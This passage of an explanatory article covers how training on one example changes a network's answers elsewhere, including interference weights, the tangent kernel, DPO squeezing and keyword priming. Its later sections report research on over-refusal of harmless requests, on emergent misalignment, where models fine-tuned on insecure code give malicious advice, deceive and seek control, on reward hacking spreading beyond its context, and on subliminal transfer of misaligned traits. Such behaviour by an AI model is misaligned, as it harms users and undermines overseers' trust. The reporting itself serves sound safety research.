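The same crowding occurs in the signals that pass between a network's layers. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", often as a direction in a layer's output space. Superposition means storing more features than the layer has dimensions, in directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks that had to compress features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them.

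One of these networks had five features and two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it arranged all five as a regular pentagon. If one feature is active with strength 1, the readings for its two neighbors are about 0.31 and the readings for the other two are about −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31. The bias also lowers the active feature's own reading, but slightly larger weights restore it.

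This filter fails when several features are active at once, because their interference adds up. But rare features seldom coincide. If two independent features are each active 2% of the time, both are active only 0.04% of the time, so sharing dimensions adds little error compared with leaving a feature out. A linear version of the network never benefited from superposition, because it could not filter out the interference. In the linear associative memory, choosing the highest score filters out interference in a similar way.

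### Connections that nobody needs

If two layers store their features in superposition, the connections between those features must share weights too. Olah, Turner and Conerly call this weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). They trained a small network to compress 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network has 2,000 weights besides its biases, but multiplying its encoding matrix by its decoding matrix gives 10,000 effective connections, one for each pair of input and output features. The task requires only the 100 that connect each feature to itself. Most of the others are interference weights, side effects of the compression that increase the loss or at best leave it unchanged.

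To tell real weights from interference weights, Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start and compared the two networks weight by weight. The real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They had stopped training early because the result looked more like a real language model. With full training, the two networks agreed perfectly on the real weights but still not on the interference weights. Size alone does not reliably separate the two kinds, which overlapped in size in a more complex toy model.

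Olah and colleagues describe the note as "very preliminary", but Turner, Wu and Batson have since found such connections in a trained transformer, the type of network behind language models (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). Their transformer has one layer and 2.9 million weights, which expand into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favors "utions" as the next token. That pair never occurs in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Other paths through the network outweigh it, and the harm is small.

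Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss near 3.3. But editing a single stored weight can't remove just one connection. Each token enters this network as 256 numbers, and changing one of those numbers for "IN" shifts practically all of its 4,096 direct connections to output tokens. A gradient update therefore also changes connections that play no part in the example, though most of these have little effect on the output.

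### Do transformers store facts this way?

Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A feed-forward layer has the form of an associative memory. Zhong and colleagues treat each row of its first matrix as a key and the matching row of its second matrix as a value. The layer measures the input's overlap with every key, sets negative overlaps to zero, and adds up the values, each weighted by its key's overlap. These memories persist after training, whereas attention builds temporary ones from the current text.

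Gradient descent can also produce the required weights. Nichani and colleagues show that, for fixed keys and values, a single step from zero gives exactly the sum of outer products when the loss rewards overlap between the output and the right value. According to *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), many steps with the usual loss for predicting tokens give a weighted sum, whose coefficients can differ. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites an analysis in which token frequency and the correlations between token vectors affect how much the stored associations interfere.

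Nichani and colleagues trained linear memories and small feed-forward networks on growing lists of associations and recorded the longest list that each could recall with 99% accuracy. For both, the number of weights needed to store N associations grew in proportion to N log N. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can pick out a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", from among irrelevant tokens and recall the answer. It can store the facts in either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights, and it needs as many weights as there are facts, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier experiments on larger transformers had also found that the number of facts stored was nearly proportional to the number of weights.

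This is good evidence that shared weights can store facts efficiently, but weaker evidence that real models use this particular scheme, because many storage schemes could give the same proportion between facts and weights. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *MLPs are Hebbians* that, under a mild condition, any feed-forward layer is exactly equal to a sum of outer products, once its inputs have passed through the first part of the layer and a suitable rescaling. Because this holds for almost any such layer, whatever it has learned, it does not show that each term in the sum corresponds to a separate fact. The best layer they built by formula also needed about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained one to store the same facts, so the formula does not fully capture how trained layers store facts.

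### Where the analogy fails

The √(N/d) estimate assumes random keys, but the vectors in language models crowd into some directions more than others. Garcia and colleagues include this crowding in their capacity formula as a factor that multiplies the noise, and the number of weights needed grows with the square of that factor. If crowding doubles the noise, storing the same facts takes four times as many weights. Crowding also makes interference uneven, because a correction for one cue mostly affects other cues with similar keys. This can help related facts as well as harm them.

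The estimate also treats the keys as fixed. In a real network, training changes the token vectors and all the layers that turn them into keys, so facts may not remain separate entries. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, tested this with a large artificial map of places, with many separate paths leading out from one center. They trained transformers to memorize every link between neighboring places and, for some of the endpoints, to give the whole path from the center.

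The models could then give the path to endpoints they had not practiced. This is hard to explain with a lookup of individual links, because to choose the right first step from the center, a model would have to trace the path back link by link from the endpoint, which it was not trained to do. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the learned vectors formed a kind of map, in which the overlap of two vectors reflected how far apart the places were, even if the two places had never appeared together in training. They call this geometric memory and suggest that its interdependence may make single facts harder to edit or remove. On such a map, moving one vector changes its relation to all the others. The evidence for this kind of path-finding so far comes from artificial tasks, and how far language models store ordinary facts this way remains open.

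A deep network has no single fixed key for each cue, because an update in one layer changes the inputs to the next. How training on one example affects another therefore depends on the gradients of all the weights and changes as training proceeds.

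## How the effect of one example on another is calculated

In a deep network, gradients play the role that keys play in a linear memory. The effect of a small training step on the answer to another input depends on the learning rate, the error at the training input, and how much the gradients of the two outputs overlap.

### The first-order rule

Let f(x) be the network's output for the input x. The output gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output, rather than the loss, changes with each weight. The gradient of the loss is the output gradient times the error signal δ, the rate at which the loss changes with the output. With a learning rate of η, a step of plain gradient descent on x therefore changes the weights by

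```
Δw = −η δ ∇f(x)
```

To find the effect on another input x′, multiply each weight's change by the sensitivity of f(x′) to that weight, and add up the products. The result is the dot product of ∇f(x′) and Δw:

```
change in f(x′) ≈ −η × K(x′, x) × δ,   where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)
```

K is the tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. For a batch, the change is the average of this expression over the batch's examples. In the linear memory, K is the overlap of the two keys.

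The answer to x′ moves in the same direction as the answer to x if K is positive, in the opposite direction if K is negative, and hardly at all if K is near zero. The eight-weight network from the first section shows all three cases. The table gives the changes after one step of training on example A alone, with a learning rate of 0.01. The error signal at A is −1, so each calculated change is 0.01 times K. The cosine is K divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths. It is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles.

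| Input | K with A | Cosine | Output before | Calculated change | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0), example A | 26.25 | 1 | 0 | +0.2625 | 0.2625 |
| (0, 1, 3), example B | 10.5 | 0.29 | −1.5 | +0.105 | −1.395 |
| (6, −3, 1) | 2.4 | 0.03 | −9.6 | +0.024 | −9.576 |
| (1, −1, 0) | −3.6 | −0.24 | −1.6 | −0.036 | −1.6359 |

The last column comes from running the network again with its new weights. It agrees with the calculated changes to within about 0.0001.

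K gives the direction in which the output at x′ moves, but whether that move reduces the loss depends on the error at x′. If δ′ is the error signal at x′, the loss there changes by about −η × K × δ × δ′. The rise in the output for B is transfer because that output is too low, but the same rise would have been interference if the output had been too high.

### Why two dense updates can barely affect each other

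Suppose a network has four weights and the output gradients for two inputs are (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, −3, 2, −1). A step on either input changes every weight. But the products of the matching entries are 4, −6, 6 and −4, which add up to zero, so a small step on one input leaves the output for the other unchanged.

Such cancellation can be more complete in larger networks. If two examples' gradients in a model with 7 billion weights had entries of equal size and random sign, their cosine would typically be about 0.00001. A step that moved one answer by 1 would then move the other by about 0.00001.

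Real gradients have a structure that determines how much they overlap. A layer's gradient for one token is the outer product of the layer's error signal and its input, so the overlap of two such gradients is the overlap of the inputs times the overlap of the error signals. If both cosines are 0.1, the cosine for the layer is 0.01. The input (6, −3, 1) has zero overlap with example A, so the whole K of 2.4 comes from the two output weights. For longer texts, a layer's contribution is the sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each text. These terms can add up when two texts share a topic, a format or even common words.

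Swapping the two inputs does not change K, so, to first order, training on x changes the loss at x′ by the same amount as training on x′ changes the loss at x. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) tested this symmetry in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*. They trained a small network on pictures of clothing, fine-tuned copies of it on one handwritten digit each, and measured the effect on the other digits. The effects were roughly symmetric, and strongest between images of the same digit. A drawback of this symmetry is that a blurred image affects a clear one as much as the clear one affects it.

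In Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, the effects were generally asymmetric, but the asymmetry did not follow logic. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was as likely to produce "C is bigger than A" as the correct conclusion, "A is bigger than C". Small steps of plain gradient descent cannot produce asymmetric effects. The Phi-3 result therefore suggests that the steps were too large for the first-order rule to hold, or that the optimizer rescaled the gradients.

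### The rule for probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the first-order rule for such a model:

```
change in log π(x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)
```

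Here π(x′) is the list of probabilities that the model gives for x′. G is the error signal, which is the model's probabilities for x minus the desired ones (1 for the right token and 0 for the rest). K becomes a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, since raising the logit of one token can affect the logit of another. A subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each token's logit change, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

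For example, suppose a model chooses between Paris, Lyon and Astana, and only its last layer trains. K then scales every entry of G by the same factor. Suppose that factor times the learning rate is 0.5. When asked for the capital of Kazakhstan, the model gives 20% to Paris, 10% to Lyon and 70% to Astana, so G is (0.2, 0.1, −0.3). A training step on this question changes the model's logits on the question "What is the capital of France?" by −0.5 times G, or (−0.1, −0.05, 0.15).

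If the model previously gave Paris 90%, Lyon 8% and Astana 2% for France, the average of these logit changes, weighted by those probabilities, is −0.091. Subtracting this average from each logit change gives log-probability changes of −0.009 for Paris, 0.041 for Lyon and 0.241 for Astana. Paris falls to 89.1%, while Lyon rises to 8.3% and Astana to 2.5%. Lyon's probability rises even though its logit fell, because the logit for Paris fell further.

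The model predicts each token of an answer from the question and the answer tokens before it. K therefore compares combinations of question and answer, and the total effect is a sum over all the tokens of the training answer. The same rule also covers how learning one answer changes the probability of a different answer to the same question.

### What happens to other answers during fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland first illustrate the rule with a classifier of handwritten digits. Training on a 4 makes the network slightly more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but hardly affects how it classifies a 0. These effects build up over many steps, so the network assigns extra probability to 9 when shown a 4, and to 4 when shown a 9. Ren adds in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) that the pattern fades as training converges, when the network has learned the digits well enough to correct it.

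Ren and Sutherland's language model experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They drew 5,000 training examples from each of two datasets that give a preferred and a rejected answer to every question. During training, they repeatedly measured the probability of many kinds of answer to 500 of the questions.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers raised their probability throughout training. Rephrased versions of these answers, and the rejected answers, became more likely at first and then less likely, although the model never trained on them. Ren and Sutherland's explanation is that similar answers have a large K, so their probabilities rise together. As the model learns the training answer, its error on that answer shrinks, and each update raises similar answers less while still moving probability from all other answers to the training answer.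 Answers with shuffled words, which should have a small K, became less likely from the start.

The preferred answers to other training questions were the exception. Their probability kept rising even when the model was given the wrong question, because it was also being trained on those answers. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. This is still a hypothesis, because a higher probability for a mismatched answer does not show that the model will often write it.

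This account relies on K being large for similar texts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimated K for a related problem, in which models that learn to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones such as "How to kill a python process". Three models were fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The models then refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

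The full K for a model with 7 billion parameters would not fit in memory, so Lu and colleagues approximated its size for only the first token of the response. This estimate was high between harmful requests and similar-sounding harmless ones, and it changed little during fine-tuning. However, the size of K does not show the direction of an effect, and each group contained only 25 prompts. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained the model, before safety training, to represent the two kinds of request differently. This should reduce K, and the model then refused fewer harmless requests. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, also found that training data with a larger K with respect to earlier knowledge caused more forgetting.

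### The squeezing effect

Some training methods also lower the probability of certain answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. When Ren and Sutherland continued this training for long enough, both answers became less likely, and so did every other kind of answer they tracked.

The probability had shifted to the tokens that the model rated most likely. Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. In supervised fine-tuning, the log probability of the training answers had risen more slowly, from −130 to −90.

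They call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from the softmax. To make an answer less likely, the training step reverses the sign of the usual gradient. This lowers that answer's logit and raises the logit of every other answer in proportion to that other answer's current probability, so the logit of the most likely alternative rises the most. The table shows one step for four possible answers, with the learning rate times K set to 1.

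| Answer | Before | After pushing Lille down | After pushing Paris down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| Lyon | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Nice | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Lille | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

A training step that pushes down Lille's probability lowers it by less than one percentage point but raises Paris's by nine. Almost all of that gain comes from Lyon and Nice, which the step did not target. If the step pushes down Paris instead, the probability Paris loses is spread over all the others.

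Ren and Sutherland prove two parts of this for a model in which only the last layer trains: the answer the step pushes down always becomes less likely, and the most likely of the other answers always becomes more likely. The remaining answers usually become less likely if the model already strongly favors one answer and the step pushes down an unlikely one.

The proof covers a step that only lowers an answer's probability, whereas DPO also raises the probability of the preferred answer. Ren acknowledges that the squeezing cancels if the two pushes are equally strong and apply to the same text, but argues that it returns in practice because the two answers soon diverge and the pushes then apply to different contexts. In a toy model with 16 tokens, training on positive examples alone flattened the predicted probabilities, while training on positive and negative examples together made them more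 concentrated. The one-step proof therefore cannot by itself explain what happens in DPO, where the evidence for squeezing is largely experimental.

One of these experiments tested a remedy for squeezing. If squeezing is worst for unlikely answers, making the rejected answers more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore included the rejected answers in the supervised fine-tuning. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than an ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four rounds of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The model's other answers also lost probability more slowly, as the explanation implies.

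Later work applies the idea to other kinds of training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that process images and text, and attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns a low probability. *SPS* (2026) argues that squeezing also narrows the range of solutions a model tries during reinforcement learning.

### When the old material is already well learned

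If the network's answer to x′ is exactly right, the error signal δ′ is zero, and the first-order rule gives no change in the loss there. But the answer can still move, and any move away from the right answer is harmful. Calculating this harm requires the next term of the approximation. For the loss on old material, it gives

```
change in old loss ≈ g · Δw + ½ Δwᵀ H Δw
```

Here g is the gradient of the old loss. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The second term measures the curvature of the loss along the direction of the step.

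In the small network, the step on A changes the answer for the input (1, −1, 0) from −1.6 to about −1.636. If the right answer is −1.5, the loss on that input rises by about 0.0042. The gradient term accounts for 0.0036 of this rise and the curvature term for 0.0006. If the right answer is −1.6, the gradient term is zero and the curvature term accounts for the whole rise.

Suppose the loss is squared error and the network's answers on the old examples were exactly right. The curvature term is then half the square of the change in each answer, averaged over those examples. The first-order rule gives that change, so K still determines the damage. Because the change is squared, the sign of K no longer matters, and halving K reduces the damage to a quarter.

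In language modeling, the average gradient can be close to zero even when the gradients for individual texts are not. Suppose half of the training texts continue a phrase with one word and half with another. The best prediction is then 50% for each word. Each text's gradient still pushes the prediction toward its own word, but these gradients average to zero. The average loss is still curved at this point, because moving the prediction in either direction raises it.

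Curvature also makes repeated steps in one direction much more harmful than scattered ones. Damage from the curvature term grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so 100 equal steps in the same direction cause 10,000 times the damage of one step. If the 100 steps point in random directions with similar curvature, they typically move the weights only 10 times as far as one step and cause about 100 times the damage. A long series of batches on one narrow topic is closer to the same-direction case than a mixture of topics is, unless the steps happen to avoid the directions in which the old loss curves steeply.

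### Where the approximation breaks down

The tangent kernel depends on the weights, so it changes during training. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that it stays constant only in the limit of an infinitely wide network. In that limit, each weight hardly moves and the hidden layers learn no new features, so it is a poor model of real training. In a digit classifier that Ren trained for 1,000 passes through the data, K was erratic for about the first 30 passes. After that, its size still changed considerably, but the ranking of which digits affected each other most stayed fairly stable. K measured at one point in training is therefore more useful for predicting where side effects will occur than how large they will become.

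Adam rescales each weight's update, so the overlap that matters is between the rescaled update from one example and the gradient of the other. For example, the gradients (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, −3, 2, −1) have zero overlap, so a small step of plain gradient descent on the first example barely changes the second answer. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, so the relevant overlap is between (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, −3, 2, −1), which is 2, and the second answer changes. Momentum complicates the calculation further, and Ren's analysis leaves out both effects.

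In fine-tuning with very small steps, rounding adds another discrepancy, because the rule describes the effect of the exact weight changes.

The approximation is also inaccurate for large steps. If the learning rate for the step on A is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the first-order rule gives an output of 2.625 for A, but the actual output is 1.65 because the step makes the second unit's sum negative and the ReLU switches the unit off. Even when no unit switches off, the terms that the rule omits grow with the square of the learning rate.

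### Opposing signals

Large training steps can alternately help and harm the same examples. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2024) found this in a ResNet-18, a common image network, as it learned to sort small photographs into ten classes. Each step was calculated from the entire training set, so differences between batches could not be the cause.

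After each step, the researchers looked for the images whose loss had changed the most. They found pairs of groups that shared a prominent feature but had different correct labels. In one pair, the first group showed planes against a blue sky and the second showed other objects against a blue sky. The shared background gives these images strongly overlapping gradients, but their errors have opposite signs. One step made the network more likely to predict "plane" for every image with sky, which lowered the loss on the planes and raised it on the other objects, and the next step reversed this.

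The swings grew because of curvature. When the loss has curvature h in some direction, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 2.1, the factor is −1.1, so each step lands on the other side of the lowest point and 10% further away. The sky images were a small part of the data, so the swings barely affected the total loss until they became large enough to make it jump. A plain sky-colored square produced the same alternating predictions, which supports the idea that the background was responsible.

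At every step, the loss rose on about half of the training images, whether the step used the full training set or an ordinary batch. The average loss still tended to fall because the decreases slightly outweighed the increases. Successful training therefore normally harms some individual examples, but most of this harm is temporary as long as those examples remain in the training data.

The swings may even be useful. Another image network relied more and more on such features when its learning rate was small enough to prevent the swings, but its reliance slowly declined when the steps were larger. Adam reduced the swings in a small test network by taking shorter steps in the directions where the loss curved most steeply.

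Rosenfeld and Risteski identified the groups by eye, without defining them formally. They worked mainly with images but saw similar behavior in text, such as in whether punctuation comes before or after a closing quotation mark. Later studies of how examples affect each other, including those by Ren and Sutherland and by Lu and colleagues, examined language model fine-tuning. They tracked how answers drift over a whole run rather than how they swing between steps.

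## Measured side effects of learning one new fact or habit

After training on a short text that links joy with the color vermilion, a language model may also describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. According to the first-order rule, such side effects come from overlapping gradients, which the tangent kernel measures, but the rule doesn't explain why the gradients overlap.

One explanation for these side effects is accidental overlap, where the network happens to store unrelated pieces of content in similar directions. These side effects should look arbitrary and differ between models initialized with different random weights. The other explanation is generalization along a shared feature, where training changes something the model uses in many situations, such as a tendency to give bad advice, and so changes its behavior in all of them. In that case, the side effects should follow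 a recognizable pattern, and blocking the feature should prevent them.

### Teaching a model one odd text

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching language models 1,320 short texts, each in a separate experiment. Every text contained one of 12 keywords, which were colors, places, jobs or foods. The texts ranged from plain facts through fantastical stories to scrambled words. In each experiment, the text replaced one of the eight examples in every batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches, while training otherwise continued as usual.

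Each text has two scores. The memorization score is the keyword's probability in its own text after training, divided by its probability there before training. The priming score is the average of this ratio when the keyword follows other phrases on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". A score of 1 means the probability did not change.

One of the texts ends by claiming that joy "is most often associated with the color vermilion". After learning this text, Google's PaLM 2 also used "vermilion" to describe sand, human skin and polluted water, which it said was "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

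A keyword can have a high priming score and still be unlikely, since a rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a score of 100. But when Sun and colleagues had PaLM 2 generate text freely, it did use the keywords more often, and in some cases a keyword replaced an answer the model had previously given with high confidence.

Of eight measurements taken before training, the keyword's probability in its own text best predicted priming. When that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, the text usually caused priming, and when it was higher, the text caused very little. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Llama and Gemma. In PaLM 2, it appeared after only three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart. Priming was much weaker but still present across themes, for example when a text about a color was followed by a question about jobs. This difference favors a shared feature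 as the explanation, as if the model had learned that vermilion is a good answer to questions about color. The small effect across themes could be accidental.

Surprising keywords may cause more priming because their probability has further to rise. Suppose training raises the keyword's probability in its own text to 50%, and 30% of the rise in its log-odds carries over to other phrases. A keyword that was rare in those phrases would become about 32 times as likely there if its probability in its own text started at 1 in 100,000, but only about twice as likely if it started at 1 in 10.

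On this account, priming should grow along with memorization. Sun and colleagues found this in PaLM 2 during the first five training steps, but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say the mechanism "still eludes us". When they put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker, so the link seems to depend largely on how the weights change.

Surprise alone is probably not enough to cause strong priming. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared texts that contradict common knowledge with ordinary texts and scrambled versions, all containing the same keywords. The contradictory texts caused the most priming. After training on one that said mammals arrived 79 million years ago, the model also used 79 for their running speed. The scrambled texts caused much less priming,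 even though their words are also hard to predict.

### Two ways to reduce priming

If a surprising keyword causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this on the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming. They had another model rewrite each text to lead up to the keyword gradually. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion now described a bright red-orange color before naming it. This "stepping-stone" rewriting reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. Plain rephrasing reduced priming less, so varied wording alone does not explain the reduction.

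The second remedy undoes part of the update instead of changing the text. At the end of training, Sun and colleagues reset the 8% of weights that had changed the most to their old values. Priming fell by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. Memorization stayed largely intact, and PaLM 2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before.

This suggests that the side effects depend heavily on the largest weight changes, while the memory of the text is spread more widely. When Sun and colleagues instead kept only the largest 15% of the changes, both memorization and priming remained. Either the largest changes or the smaller ones can therefore store the text on their own.

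A simpler explanation is that removing the largest changes also makes the whole update smaller, and a smaller update might lose its weaker effects on other phrases first. Shrinking all the changes by the same factor would test this. The 8% cutoff is also unlikely to hold for every model and text. In the 2024 experiments, which used longer texts and an older model, resetting the 20% of weights with the largest changes erased the learned keywords completely.

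### Do new facts teach a model to guess?

Fine-tuning data often contains facts the model does not know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning such facts makes a model worse at recalling what it already knew. They asked PaLM 2 about each fact 170 times and classified the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

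The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had not yet learned most of the unknown facts, and they had done little harm. By 50 passes, it had learned everything in the training data. A model trained only on unknown facts then answered 56% of the best-known test questions correctly, down from 96% at the earlier stopping point. With training on only the best-known facts, accuracy stayed above 98%.

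A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

```
accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data: known facts learned)
                    − 8.3 × (share of data: unknown facts learned)
```

The same pattern appeared for kinds of facts that were absent from the training data, although the two effects shrank to about 3 points each. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support, which would be generalization along a shared feature.

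In support of this, they replaced the answers to questions whose answers the model did not know with "I don't know". With the original answers, long training had lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 38.8%. With the replacements, accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8% even after long training. But the replacement also removed the new facts from the training data, so the result does not rule out that those facts were interfering with old ones.

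Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the damage in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell about 15 percentage points from its peak. Training only on known facts caused no such drop.

They then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real city names, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points for the name-like places but by no more than 4 for the random identifiers. The model knew nothing about either kind of place before training and had to learn just as many facts in both cases, so neither a habit of guessing nor a general shortage of storage is likely to have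 caused the larger drop.

The experiment also used two intermediate kinds of names. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts of each kind. Similarity is the average cosine between the model's internal vectors for the invented places and those for real cities, measured before fine-tuning.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
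| Name pieces, two replaced by identifier tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name pieces, one replaced by an identifier token | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name pieces only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The linear associative memory predicts this order. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The keys overlap partly because the model represents both names as cities. A simple detector for "is a city", applied to the model's internal vectors, ranked the four kinds of names in the same order. Representing Bergadena as a city is reasonable, but the update does damage because it also changes the answers for other cities, to which the correction is irrelevant.

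Kaplan and colleagues also compared two penalties during training. A penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. In the experiment with invented places, a penalty on the size of the weight changes hardly helped unless it was strong enough to hinder learning. The total distance the weights move is therefore a poor predictor of the damage.

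The side effects also depend on how similarly the questions are worded. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies and varied the wording and meaning of the test questions separately. After a model had learned new facts through one kind of question, its performance fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. The larger drop is closer to accidental overlap, since shared words are a poor reason for one answer to affect another.

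Dang and colleagues found that the affected models attended less to the person's name in the question, and so relied more on the surrounding words. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, attention to names recovered and accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. This final portion also helped with types of facts that it did not include, so it did more than restore the specific facts it contained.

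### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that learning a narrow bad habit can change a model's behavior much more widely than learning a fact. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without being asked to. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not show the effect, nor did models trained on insecure code with a harmless educational purpose.

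The result of the educational control is hard to explain by accidental overlap between code and conversation, because the code was insecure in both cases. The two cases differed in what the code implied about the intentions behind it, which suggests that the model learned something like "act harmfully".

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Nadaf studied a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning and found a small set of directions in its internal vectors for the persona, the character a model adopts in its answers. Removing these directions from the model's signals throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up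 to 45.4% misaligned answers.

The first training step on insecure code already pushed the model further toward broad misalignment than a first step on the same code with an educational framing. However, blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment does not show that a model could learn the narrow behavior without the broad misalignment.

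*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a way to make a habit spread beyond the context in which it was learned. A model that learns a behavior under an instruction to play a character, such as a "playful mentor", can end up showing it mainly under that instruction. The researchers first trained the model to give its normal responses even when instructed to play the character, and then taught it the behavior. The behavior spread more widely in all nine cases tested. For reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, a measure of how confined the habit was to its training context fell from 18.5 points to about zero. The size of the side effect thus depends on how closely the training context resembles the model's usual character.

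The main rival explanation is closer to forgetting. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier training to behave well, so older behavior returns. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations. Neither a single "harmful" feature nor a general loss of good behavior easily explains this difference. Researchers have found emergent misalignment in many model families and sizes, but the cause is still disputed because they have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

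### Subliminal learning

Even training data with no visible connection to a behavior can pass it on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed the 23 to 38% of answers that were in the wrong format, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then took a copy of the same model without the instruction, the "student", and fine-tuned it on the remaining numbers. When they asked for its favorite animal, the student often named the teacher's. They called this subliminal learning and showed that it can also pass on misaligned behavior.

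*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a teacher that had been given a preference for cats. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its answers, and the student trained on the teacher's numbers named them in 91.1%. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, named cats in 2.9%, so fine-tuning on numbers alone does not create the preference.

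Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student were different models, so the numbers do not seem to contain a code that any model could read. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that even shuffling the numbers within an answer destroys the effect.

### Why shared starting weights matter

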